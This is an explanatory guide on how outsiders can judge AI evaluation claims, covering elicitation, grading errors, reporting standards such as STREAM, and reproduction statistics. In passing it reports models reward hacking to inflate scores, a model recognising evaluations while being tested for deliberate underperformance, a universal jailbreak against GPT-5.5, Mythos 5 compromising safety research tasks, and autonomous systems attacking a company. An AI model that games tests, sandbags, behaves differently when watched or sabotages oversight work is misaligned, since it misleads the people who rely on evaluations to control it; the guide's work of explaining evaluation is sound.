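# How newcomers can judge which AI evaluation claims and evaluators to trust

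## What an evaluation claim says and why outsiders struggle to check it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer has prevented it from doing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Developers run evaluations before they release a model and use the results to decide whether to release it and with what protections. Policymakers, journalists, insurers and customers then get those results second-hand, often as one number in an announcement. This makes the results hard to judge, because "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide drawn from the developer's own experience.

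Few outsiders can inspect the evaluation behind a claim. Some lack the skill, and even skilled researchers usually lack access to the model version, test questions or logs. Many therefore look to a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests or reviews a model it did not develop. That helps only if they can tell a good evaluator from a bad one. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) recounts a workshop where Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that nobody had a clear framework for which evaluators to trust, and in what areas. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge."

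The question became pressing in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then pledged to admit outside evaluators. California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois had already passed a law that, from January 2028, will require developers of the most advanced models to commission independent audits if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

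### The parts of a claim

An evaluation claim such as "Model X scores 70% on a test of hacking skill" (an invented example) can be true and still mislead a reader, because the score depends on several choices the reader cannot see.

A product name such as "Model X" can refer to many different systems. Developers revise models between testing and release. They can also change how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and switch its safeguards (the filters, monitors and trained refusals that block harmful use) on or off. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union, warns that different hosting providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body,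 examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not properly test whether the final configuration of its safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A reader who heard only that UK AISI had tested GPT-5.5 could wrongly assume that the institute had confirmed those safeguards worked.

A score can also depend heavily on elicitation, the work an evaluator puts into prompts, tools, time and further training to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites UK AISI's tests on simulated computer networks, where raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still climbing at the largest budget. If Model X's 70% came from a small budget,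 it is a minimum, and a determined attacker with more money would get a higher score. Elicitation can also inflate a score if the evaluator adjusts the prompts on the same questions that produce the final result. The Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests as a rule of thumb that evaluators set aside 20–30% of the questions while tuning and report scores only on those.

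A model that acts over many steps also needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts (OpenAI and others call it a harness). An evaluation also needs a grader to decide which answers are correct, which may be a person, a simple program or a second AI model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example of how much both matter. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which models try to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

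Grading errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete at a set rate of reliability, measured by how long a human would need. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring to get credit for work it has not done. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

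A percentage alone also doesn't show how many attempts the model had at each task. Suppose Model X has a 70% chance of solving any task on each try, and that the tries are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Its chance of succeeding all three times is 0.7³, or about 34%. A company could truthfully report any of these three figures. Engineers call the at-least-once measure pass@k and the every-time measure pass^k, where k is the number of tries. For hacking, the 97% may matter most, since an intruder who can retry needs to get in only once. For a customer-service agent, the 34% is closer to what users would notice.

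A score also depends on which tasks the evaluator used. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the site of Canada's innovation ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluator drew another hundred questions of the same kind, the score could plausibly fall anywhere from 74% to 89%. The same calculation for 70 out of 100 gives roughly 60% to 78%, so a rival model that scores 75% may be no better. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, may also mean that the score partly measures memory. And an average over easy and hard tasks can hide the one result a security official cares about.

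Even if the evaluator handled all of this well, a reader still has to get from "70% on this test" to "good at hacking", and from there to "dangerous". Those steps depend on what researchers call construct validity (whether the test measures the skill it is supposed to measure) and external validity (whether the result would hold in real conditions). Realistic tests can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one tester says that responsibly testing whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Testers therefore often use a less realistic substitute.

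Another obstacle is that models can behave differently when the setting looks like a test. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if it had reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly. But its reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, showed clear signs in 52% of the samples that it had recognised this kind of evaluation, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. OpenAI treats the good behaviour as reassuring and the traces as a reason for caution. That seems right, because a model's behaviour in a test it has recognised is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

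### Tests, reviews and audits

When a company announces that outsiders have "evaluated" a model, they may have done any of several quite different jobs.

A capability test checks whether a model can do something at all. A genuine success shows that it can, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since better elicitation might have changed the result. In a safeguard test, the evaluator tries to get past the model's protections. One working attack is strong evidence that the protections are vulnerable, while a failed attack shows only that this attacker did not get through in the time available. For example, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that drew forbidden hacking content from the model on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. If a model refuses to write an exploit, a safeguard tester records a success for the developer,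 but a capability tester learns nothing about whether the model could have written it.

Two related kinds of evaluation are also common. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody forces it, and Anthropic uses "safety eval" in roughly this sense. A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with the model's help than with, say, an internet search.

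Reviewing a company's own risk report is different from testing a model. The developer argues that a risk is low, and an outsider reads the argument, asks for the evidence and judges whether the conclusion follows. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, draws a similar distinction between "fact generation" and "evidence analysis". He counts METR's and UK AISI's dangerous-capability tests as fact generation, and METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as evidence analysis. He thinks the skills differ so much that it is not obvious any one organisation should do both.

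An audit examines the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor might ask how well the company guards its models against theft, how it uses unreleased models internally, and who has the authority to stop a launch. A model's score on a hacking test doesn't help answer those questions. Shlegeris complains that the audit literature, including this paper, conflates fact-finding with analysis. A reader who sees "independently evaluated" needs to know which of these jobs the evaluator did before giving the phrase weight.

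### Who evaluates, and what they can see

Evaluators differ in who pays them and how much of the company they can examine. The following pattern is typical, though contracts vary a good deal.

| Evaluator | Who usually pays | What it normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | Unreleased models, training records, internal discussion |
| Nonprofits such as METR | Donors and foundations; companies often add free use of their models | The public interface; by agreement, unreleased models, reasoning traces and some internal documents |
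| Commercial testers | The developer, or a customer or insurer | Whatever the contract allows |
| Academics | Universities and research grants | The public interface, published papers, models that anyone can download |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Some models before release, usually by agreement with the developer |

AI companies see the most of their own models but also have the most at stake in the results. At the 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." Academics owe the companies little but work from outside, and several speakers at the workshop wanted legal protection for them as well. Government institutes have public money and a public mandate. According to NIST (2026), the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests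 general abilities such as software engineering and mathematics and works with other agencies to test models' potential for cyber, chemical and biological misuse. But the GPT-5.5 episode shows that government evaluators are not guaranteed access to the final product.

Brundage and colleagues find that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers who give evaluators more access typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some of these contracts include redaction rights, which let the company remove information from an evaluator's public report. Embedded evaluators have the most access. They are outsiders who work inside the company and can use its internal systems.

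METR's relationship with AI companies can give outsiders reasons both to trust it and to doubt it. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it says on its website that these companies supplied access and tokens. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, four companies let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. The companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public version, though METR says they had no editorial control.

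### Choosing between experts

Philosophers studied this problem long before AI evaluation existed. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other. Unlike another expert, a novice has no opinions in the field worth comparing with theirs. Goldman argued that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have decent reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. He was disagreeing with another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman listed five sources of evidence a novice can use, and each of the main proposals for judging AI evaluations relies on one or two of them.

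Goldman's list starts with the arguments the experts offer. Much of an expert's argument is what he calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. Most journalists, for example, cannot tell whether the prompts for Model X were strong enough, but anyone can check whether the evaluator disclosed the number of attempts, so that point is exoteric. A novice can also watch the experts debate. If one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign that the first has greater expertise, although Goldman cautions that a skilled debater can give the same impression through polish alone. People who want outsiders to rely on full disclosure are counting on this kind of evidence. They favour a reporting standard, a list of what an evaluation report must disclose for readers to judge it, partly so that rival experts have something to criticise.

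Goldman spends much of the paper explaining why agreement among other experts is often not an easy way to decide whom to trust. A guru's thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. (David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle behind this.) On Goldman's account, a second opinion adds weight when it is reached by a separate route, such as an independent experiment. Reproduction, in which someone else runs the same test and gets the same result, is useful for this reason. A second laboratory that gets 70% on its own equipment is better evidence than ten news stories that repeat one company's 70%, because the stories would repeat the figure whether it was right or wrong.

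A novice can also ask who vouches for the expert. Goldman treats ratings, degrees and professional credentials as appraisals by "meta-experts". Supporters of accreditation and of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want more of this evidence. In accreditation, an authorised body formally recognises that an evaluator is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. IVOs would be private bodies that certify AI systems against stated requirements, under a licence or other official recognition. But a credential is only as good as the certifier's knowledge. Goldman mentions the mental health profession, where the psychologist Robyn Dawes found many credentials but doubtful expertise. An accreditor of AI evaluators has less to certify against than a medical board does, because the field's own standards agency sees consistent practice as only just emerging.

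Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid, though it does not prove that anyone lied, since companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs. In AI evaluation, people disagree about whether conflicts of interest (ties of money, employment or relationship that could bias an evaluator or reasonably appear to) should disqualify an evaluator or only be disclosed. Goldman's test works best when one expert has a stake and the other has none. It helps much less when both have one, or when a whole field shares a bias, for instance because its funding depends on making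 its findings sound weighty.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice can't now assess a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see whether it was right. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown expertise that a novice can verify without learning any astronomy, and she can then vouch for others whom she has trained or assessed. Some evaluation claims can be checked in the same way, because once a model is on sale, thousands of strangers find out whether its safeguards hold. Claims about rare disasters are harder to check this way, because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with both a sound assessment and a lucky one.

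The proposal to rely on experts with deep access to the companies depends most on those experts' track records, and to a lesser extent on other experts' appraisals of them. The outsider sees only part of the evidence and argument, and must rely on the evaluator's reputation for the rest. Goldman calls his own conclusion mixed, and one of his examples shows why. A juror who hears two rival expert witnesses cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each has been right. A reporter with an hour to write about a model launch has little more chance to check the evaluators' records.

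## Relying on what the report discloses

A reader who cannot judge an evaluator can try judging the evaluator's report instead. On this view, who ran a test matters little if the report contains enough for other people to find the mistakes. Neither a company's incentive to flatter its model nor an institute's good reputation determines whether its evaluation is sound. If the report discloses the questions, prompts and grading, competent critics can assess the evaluation, and readers with no expertise benefit from the critics' work. Those readers can also do some of the checking themselves. For example, they can notice that a report on biological risks never gives a sample question.

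Relying on disclosure worked with OpenAI's report on o3, a model it released in April 2025. OpenAI had run the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The report stated that OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%, so a reader who saw only the earlier scores could have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better at virology. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, could explain the discrepancy because OpenAI had named the format it used.

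### What a complete report contains

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out what a model report would need to contain about benchmarks of chemical and biological skills. Model reports, also called system cards, are the documents that developers publish alongside new models. The standard was written after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the further detail. McCaslin and colleagues think a report needs full marks on every criterion before outsiders can properly scrutinise the tests. A report gets no credit for details that readers would have to look up in the benchmark's original paper.

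STREAM's examples concern pathogens. As a harmless alternative, suppose a company fears that Model X could turn first-time bakers into professionals, and tests the model with 80 questions about failed loaves. The invented sentences below cover only part of what each group requires.

| Group | A sentence that falls short | A sentence that complies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | "We tested Model X's knowledge of baking." | "This test shows whether Model X could help a first-time baker rescue a failed loaf. Before testing, we decided that a score under 40%, the average for untrained people, would be strong evidence that it could not." |
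| Test construction, grading and scoring | "Experts graded the answers." | "Three professional bakers graded all 80 written answers without knowing which came from the model, and agreed on 72 of them." |
| Model elicitation | "We used advanced prompting to bring out the model's best performance." | "We tested the released model without its trained refusals, and gave it web search, five attempts per question and 20,000 tokens per attempt." |
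| Model performance | "Model X remained well below worrying levels." | "Over eight runs, Model X averaged 52% (95% confidence interval 46–58%). Its best run reached 61%. Without web search it averaged 45%." |
| Baseline performance | "Model X is not yet at expert level." | "Twelve professional bakers from a trade association averaged 68%. Each had four hours, web access and a bonus for a high score." |
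| Results interpretation | "We consider the overall risk acceptable." | "We would have postponed the launch if Model X had matched the bakers, and told an outside institute so before testing. Our safety team had nine working days with the results. Two of its seven members wanted more tests." |

The threat relevance criteria cover why the company ran the test. The report has to name the capability, the kind of person who might misuse it and how, and give a sample question with an answer. The sample question helps because a capability's name can be ambiguous. "Knowledge of baking" might mean reciting oven temperatures or working out why the dough collapsed, and the second would help a beginner much more. The report should also state which scores would count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether the company chose them in advance. A company that chooses them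 afterwards can always set the threshold just above the model's score.

Nine criteria cover how the company built and marked the test, including the number of questions, their format, and who wrote and checked the answer key. Multiple-choice options can give away the right answer, and an overly strict key can understate a model's ability, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. If people graded the answers, the report should include their qualifications and how closely they agreed. If an AI model did, readers need to know which one and whether anyone compared its marks with a human's, because AI graders sometimes favour models from their own family.

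A low score can come from a weak model, a half-hearted test or a model that refused to answer. The elicitation criteria help readers tell these apart. They require the company to identify the version it tested, say which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get round them, and describe the prompts, tools and limits. Safeguards matter because they can change which model answers, or whether any does, as happened with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested the model before launch, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's main index. Most other evaluators got refusals on flagged tasks and had to either count them as failures or retry them on the older model. A report that says only "we tested Fable 5" doesn't tell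 readers whether the older model answered some of the tasks or how refusals were scored.

For performance, STREAM requires a representative score, a margin of error, the number of runs, and either results under different conditions or a statement that the company tried none. The score is usually the average, along with the best run if a single success could do harm. Publishing results under several conditions makes it harder for a company to report only the most flattering result.

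Model X's 52% means little unless the reader knows how people score on the same questions. The baseline criteria therefore cover how many people took the test, who they were, and how much time, help and motivation they had. Unmotivated experts score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A company without human scores has to explain why and offer some other comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model with the previous one can hide a steady rise in capability, because each release looks only slightly stronger than one the company has already judged acceptable.

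The interpretation criteria apply once to the whole report. The company should state its conclusion, how that affected its decisions, and what evidence would have changed it. It should also say whether anyone disagreed, how much better the model might get over the next three to six months as users find new techniques, and how long its safety team had with the results before launch. A safety team that first sees the results just before a launch is unlikely to change much about it.

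### How company reports have scored

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 (they looked at Claude Opus 4) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from that spring. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. STREAM did not yet exist when the reports were written, so the companies could not have followed it. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers worked through the criteria separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. They invited each company's safety team to object before they finalised the scores.

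Even with partial credit, no test in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23 criteria, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. OpenAI's reporting varied by test, meeting 11 of 20 criteria for one on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one with long-form questions on biological risk. The totals vary because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

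The companies left out different things. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any of the reports, they found at least partial compliance with 16 of the 23 criteria and full compliance with 8, so each company could have improved a good deal by copying its rivals. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its version of the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite. Human scores would have changed how Gemini's results looked, because Google DeepMind had compared the model only with earlier Geminis. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published papers, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the virology test.

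None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed a company's conclusion. Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge, but a reader couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning.

These scores are now out of date, and they cover only three reports and one area of risk. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements, and they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, but it grades whole companies, so a reader can't use it to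 judge a particular report.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre at the Norwegian institute Simula, reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results for these Claude models, partly because the results relied on internal testing software or on settings that the public cannot use. The reviewers found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors'. They were more critical of the card's emphasis. Tests by UK AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but Anthropic printed this beneath what the reviewers considered a reassuring headline. The disclosure let careful readers catch the problem, though a reporter who read only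 the summary could easily have missed it.

Reporting on benchmarks in general seems to be worse. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the minimum information someone else would need to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, that minimum was the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one required detail was missing in 96.5% of cases. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average. The data came from leaderboards and community databases, so the study may have missed settings that a company published elsewhere. Even so, the gap suggests that readers should not assume developers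 document their tests better because they know their models best.

### Where the 2026 guidance draws the line

In the spring of 2025, *Audit Cards* found that most regulations and frameworks lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. By the summer of 2026, governments and at least one developer had given evaluators plenty of it. Most of this guidance calls for reports to state the purpose of the test, the exact system tested, the method and the limits of the result. It differs mainly on how much of this the public should see.

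Canada's guidance goes furthest. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) wants evaluators to "maximize transparency" by default, and sets a minimum for disclosure that includes any conflicts of interest. (AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard, also covers evaluators' independence.) To protect public safety or the test itself, ISED lets evaluators withhold dangerous datasets, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that could end up in training data.

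OpenAI's May 2026 playbook allows a wider exception. It lists what an evaluation should disclose, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and confidentiality could cover commercial secrets as well as dangerous ones. The list omits the evaluator's ties to the developer, but it goes beyond STREAM on resources by including turns, tokens, retries, time, cost and, where possible, the expected cost of each success. For example, if a model breaks into a test system on 2% of its attempts, at $10 an attempt, an attacker could expect to pay about $500 per break-in despite the low success rate. OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they looked for reward hacking and for signs that the model had detected the test. STREAM has no separate criterion for either, so a report could satisfy STREAM and still leave out something a reader needs.

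*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mostly covers what evaluators should write down and keep. It does not cover how to interpret results. Evaluators should store full logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions, and record which settings they tried and rejected. The Network wants them to report margins of error, reasoning settings and any signs that the model recognised the test, but it seldom specifies that the rest should be public. An evaluator could therefore follow the guide closely and still publish very little. The records would be most useful to an auditor or regulator with the power to ask for them.

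### Details too dangerous to print

No serious proposal would make everything public. A full account of a test on making weapons could serve as instructions for making them, and a benchmark loses much of its value once developers can train on it. ISED says evaluators may need to withhold a large share of a test set, because developers can use even the published part to generate similar questions for training.

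The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* shows what AI developers would disclose and to whom, since the Forum based it on discussions among its member companies. The public would get the research question, the general method, the models tested, sample tasks, the main findings and the limitations. Government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers would also get full threat models, detailed methods and the techniques used to enhance the model. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets would go only to those with a direct need for them, such as the developer or a national security agency. For many of these kinds of information, who gets access can depend on the results. For instance, the Forum would not publicly name a model with an unpatched weakness that could significantly increase biological risks.

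This would keep most elicitation details from the public, although without them a reader can't tell whether a low score means anything. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted these details published and that it reached no consensus. It suggests that companies could at least publish the hours they spent or the general kinds of tools they used. Some of the experts also argued that when a company says its model lacks a dangerous ability, describing how it tried to bring that ability out should give little away. That seems right, and these are also the claims that outsiders most need to check. The case for secrecy is much stronger when the model has the ability.

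The danger is a poor reason to leave out every sample question. The Forum wants at least one from each benchmark, with hazardous words blacked out if necessary. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test.

When details have to stay private, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The company then loses no marks for leaving out the details. This is better than saying nothing, but if an institute vouches for prompts that nobody else can see, readers have to trust its competence and independence, which the company's report can't establish. On the most dangerous topics, readers therefore still have to judge the people behind the report.

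### A complete report of a bad test

STREAM measures only how well a company describes its tests. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply even if the tests were highly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard to decide whether a model is safe. The bakery could flawlessly document a test of 80 multiple-choice questions on the history of bread and still learn nothing about whether Model X can rescue a loaf. An expert would see the problem at once, but would have to read the report and then point out the flaw publicly. With hundreds of pages to read and a new model every few weeks, experts may not do this before people make decisions that depend on it.

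Readers also cannot detect some omissions. Several of STREAM's criteria apply only "where applicable", for instance if the company changed a benchmark's recommended method, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a company has ignored one that applied. Readers cannot tell when a company ran a test and never mentioned it, either. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of its diesel emissions tests as a reason to demand transparency, but a company that falsifies its data can still complete every item on a reporting form. ISED adds that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming.

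A missing detail in a report is a good reason to lower one's confidence in the result immediately, but a complete report deserves more trust only after someone competent has reviewed it and published their findings.

### What to look for in ten minutes

A non-specialist can find the most telling gaps by searching a report for a few words, such as "version", "safeguards", "baseline" and "tokens". For public benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues' online tool does part of the work, with plain-language notes such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." These questions are worth checking for any result that matters:

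- Which version did the company test, and were its safeguards on? Otherwise the score may describe a different system from the one on sale.
- Is there a sample question? If not, the reader has only the company's word for what the test measures.
- How do people score on the same test? The benchmark's original paper may give the figure even if the company doesn't.
- How hard did the testers try? If the report gives no attempts, tools or token limits, "the model cannot do this" should become "the testers did not get the model to do this".
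- What result would have changed the company's conclusion? Without an answer, "low risk" is best quoted as the company's opinion.
- Who wrote, ran and graded the test, and who paid them?
- If something is missing, does the company explain why and name an outsider who has seen it? An omission with a reason and a named witness is much less worrying than one the company never mentions.

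## Relying on results that others have reproduced

A score is easier to trust when someone else has run the same test and got the same result. A company that wants a high score can choose prompts, settings and tasks that favour its model, sometimes without noticing. A rival, a customer or a university laboratory has no reason to make the same choices, so if it gets the same score, the company's choices probably didn't produce it.

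An invented example shows how much an independent check can add. A reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Model X is better at programming than its main rival. If it is better, its developer will certainly announce a win. If it isn't, the developer still has an even chance of finding a favourable comparison to announce. After an announcement, the odds that Model X is better are therefore 2 to 1, or 67%. Then a laboratory with no stake in the result compares the models using a method that is right nine times in ten, and also finds that Model X is better. The odds rise to 18 to 1, or about 95%. But a laboratory that reused the developer's questions, prompts and grader would repeat any mistakes in them, and if that guaranteed agreement with the developer, its result would leave the reader at 67%.

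A failed reproduction is a warning, but even a reproduced result can be wrong, because everyone who runs the same faulty test can get the same wrong answer.

### How big a gap luck can produce

Two runs of the same test rarely give identical scores, even when both are done honestly. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error, which estimates how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an unlimited number of similar tasks. For a score p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

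SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which models fix real bugs in published software, has 500 tasks. A model that scores 70% on it has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points, and another model that scores 73% has about the same. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 2.9 points. The 3-point gap is therefore only about one standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about three times in ten. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they take it seriously, which for a 3-point gap would require about 1,800 tasks.

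This calculation assumes the models faced different tasks. Normally they face the same tasks and often fail the same ones, so comparing them task by task removes much of the luck. A 3-point lead on 500 tasks is a lead of 15 tasks. Suppose the models got the same result on 455 tasks, and of the other 45, the rival alone solved 30 and Model X alone solved 15. If the models were equally good, each of those 45 would be a coin toss, and a split at least this lopsided would happen only about 4% of the time. The standard error of the gap falls from 2.9 points to 1.3. If they had instead disagreed on 145 tasks, split 80 to 65, the same 3-point lead would again be weak evidence. Readers can't tell from two overall scores how many tasks the models disagreed on, so small leads are much easier to judge when evaluators publish the result of every task.

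Benchmark designers often compare models without statistical tests. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, and only 16% of the benchmarks used such tests.

Running each task many times averages out the model's randomness, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from using only 500 tasks. A standard error also doesn't reflect the effects of a changed prompt, unpublished unflattering results, or a broken grader.

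### When outsiders get a different number

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, tested the model on the questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. If that margin is one standard error, as on Epoch's main charts, the 95% range would be about 49% to 61%, which still excludes Anthropic's figure. Epoch thought different settings explained the gap but couldn't say which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or the temperature.

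Both the model and the test are now outdated. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) describes GPQA as saturated, meaning that the best models all score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. It argues that a useful replacement must give up at least one of four features of the old tests: they use only text, take a human expert no more than a few hours, are easy to grade, and contain tasks on which experts still beat the models.

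Companies have also changed their settings on SWE-bench Verified. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a 2026 post whose author also wrote OpenAI's announcement that it was abandoning the benchmark, traces the changes from one release to the next. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. It tested Claude 4 on all 500, without the planning tool and with reasoning switched off. For Claude Opus 4.6 it switched reasoning on and averaged 25 runs, and for Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 it averaged 5 runs at maximum reasoning effort. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI used only 477 of the tasks. Google averaged 10 runs for Gemini 3 and appears to have used the full set.

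Some of these changes matter much more than others. Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score more precise without pushing it up or down, but leaving out tasks can raise or lower it. A model that scores 70% on 477 of 500 tasks has solved 334. Its score on all 500 would be 67% if it failed the other 23 and 71% if it solved them. That range is wider than many of the leads companies advertise. Tools and reasoning can make an even bigger difference because they change what the model can do.

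Most of these changes can happen without any intent to deceive. The post gives the example of a company that plans ten runs and loses three to a technical fault. Everyone else is ready to launch, so the staff report five runs instead of starting again. The post proposes that outside organisations run every benchmark a company cites at launch, using a copy of the model that the company submits at least a week ahead.

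It is less clear whether every model should get the same set-up. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but that prompts and settings may need to vary if the aim is to find out the most each model can do. A prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests running both the company's preferred tools and a standard set, and publishing both scores. That costs more but seems better, since a buyer could see from the gap between the scores how much of the performance depends on the company's own software.

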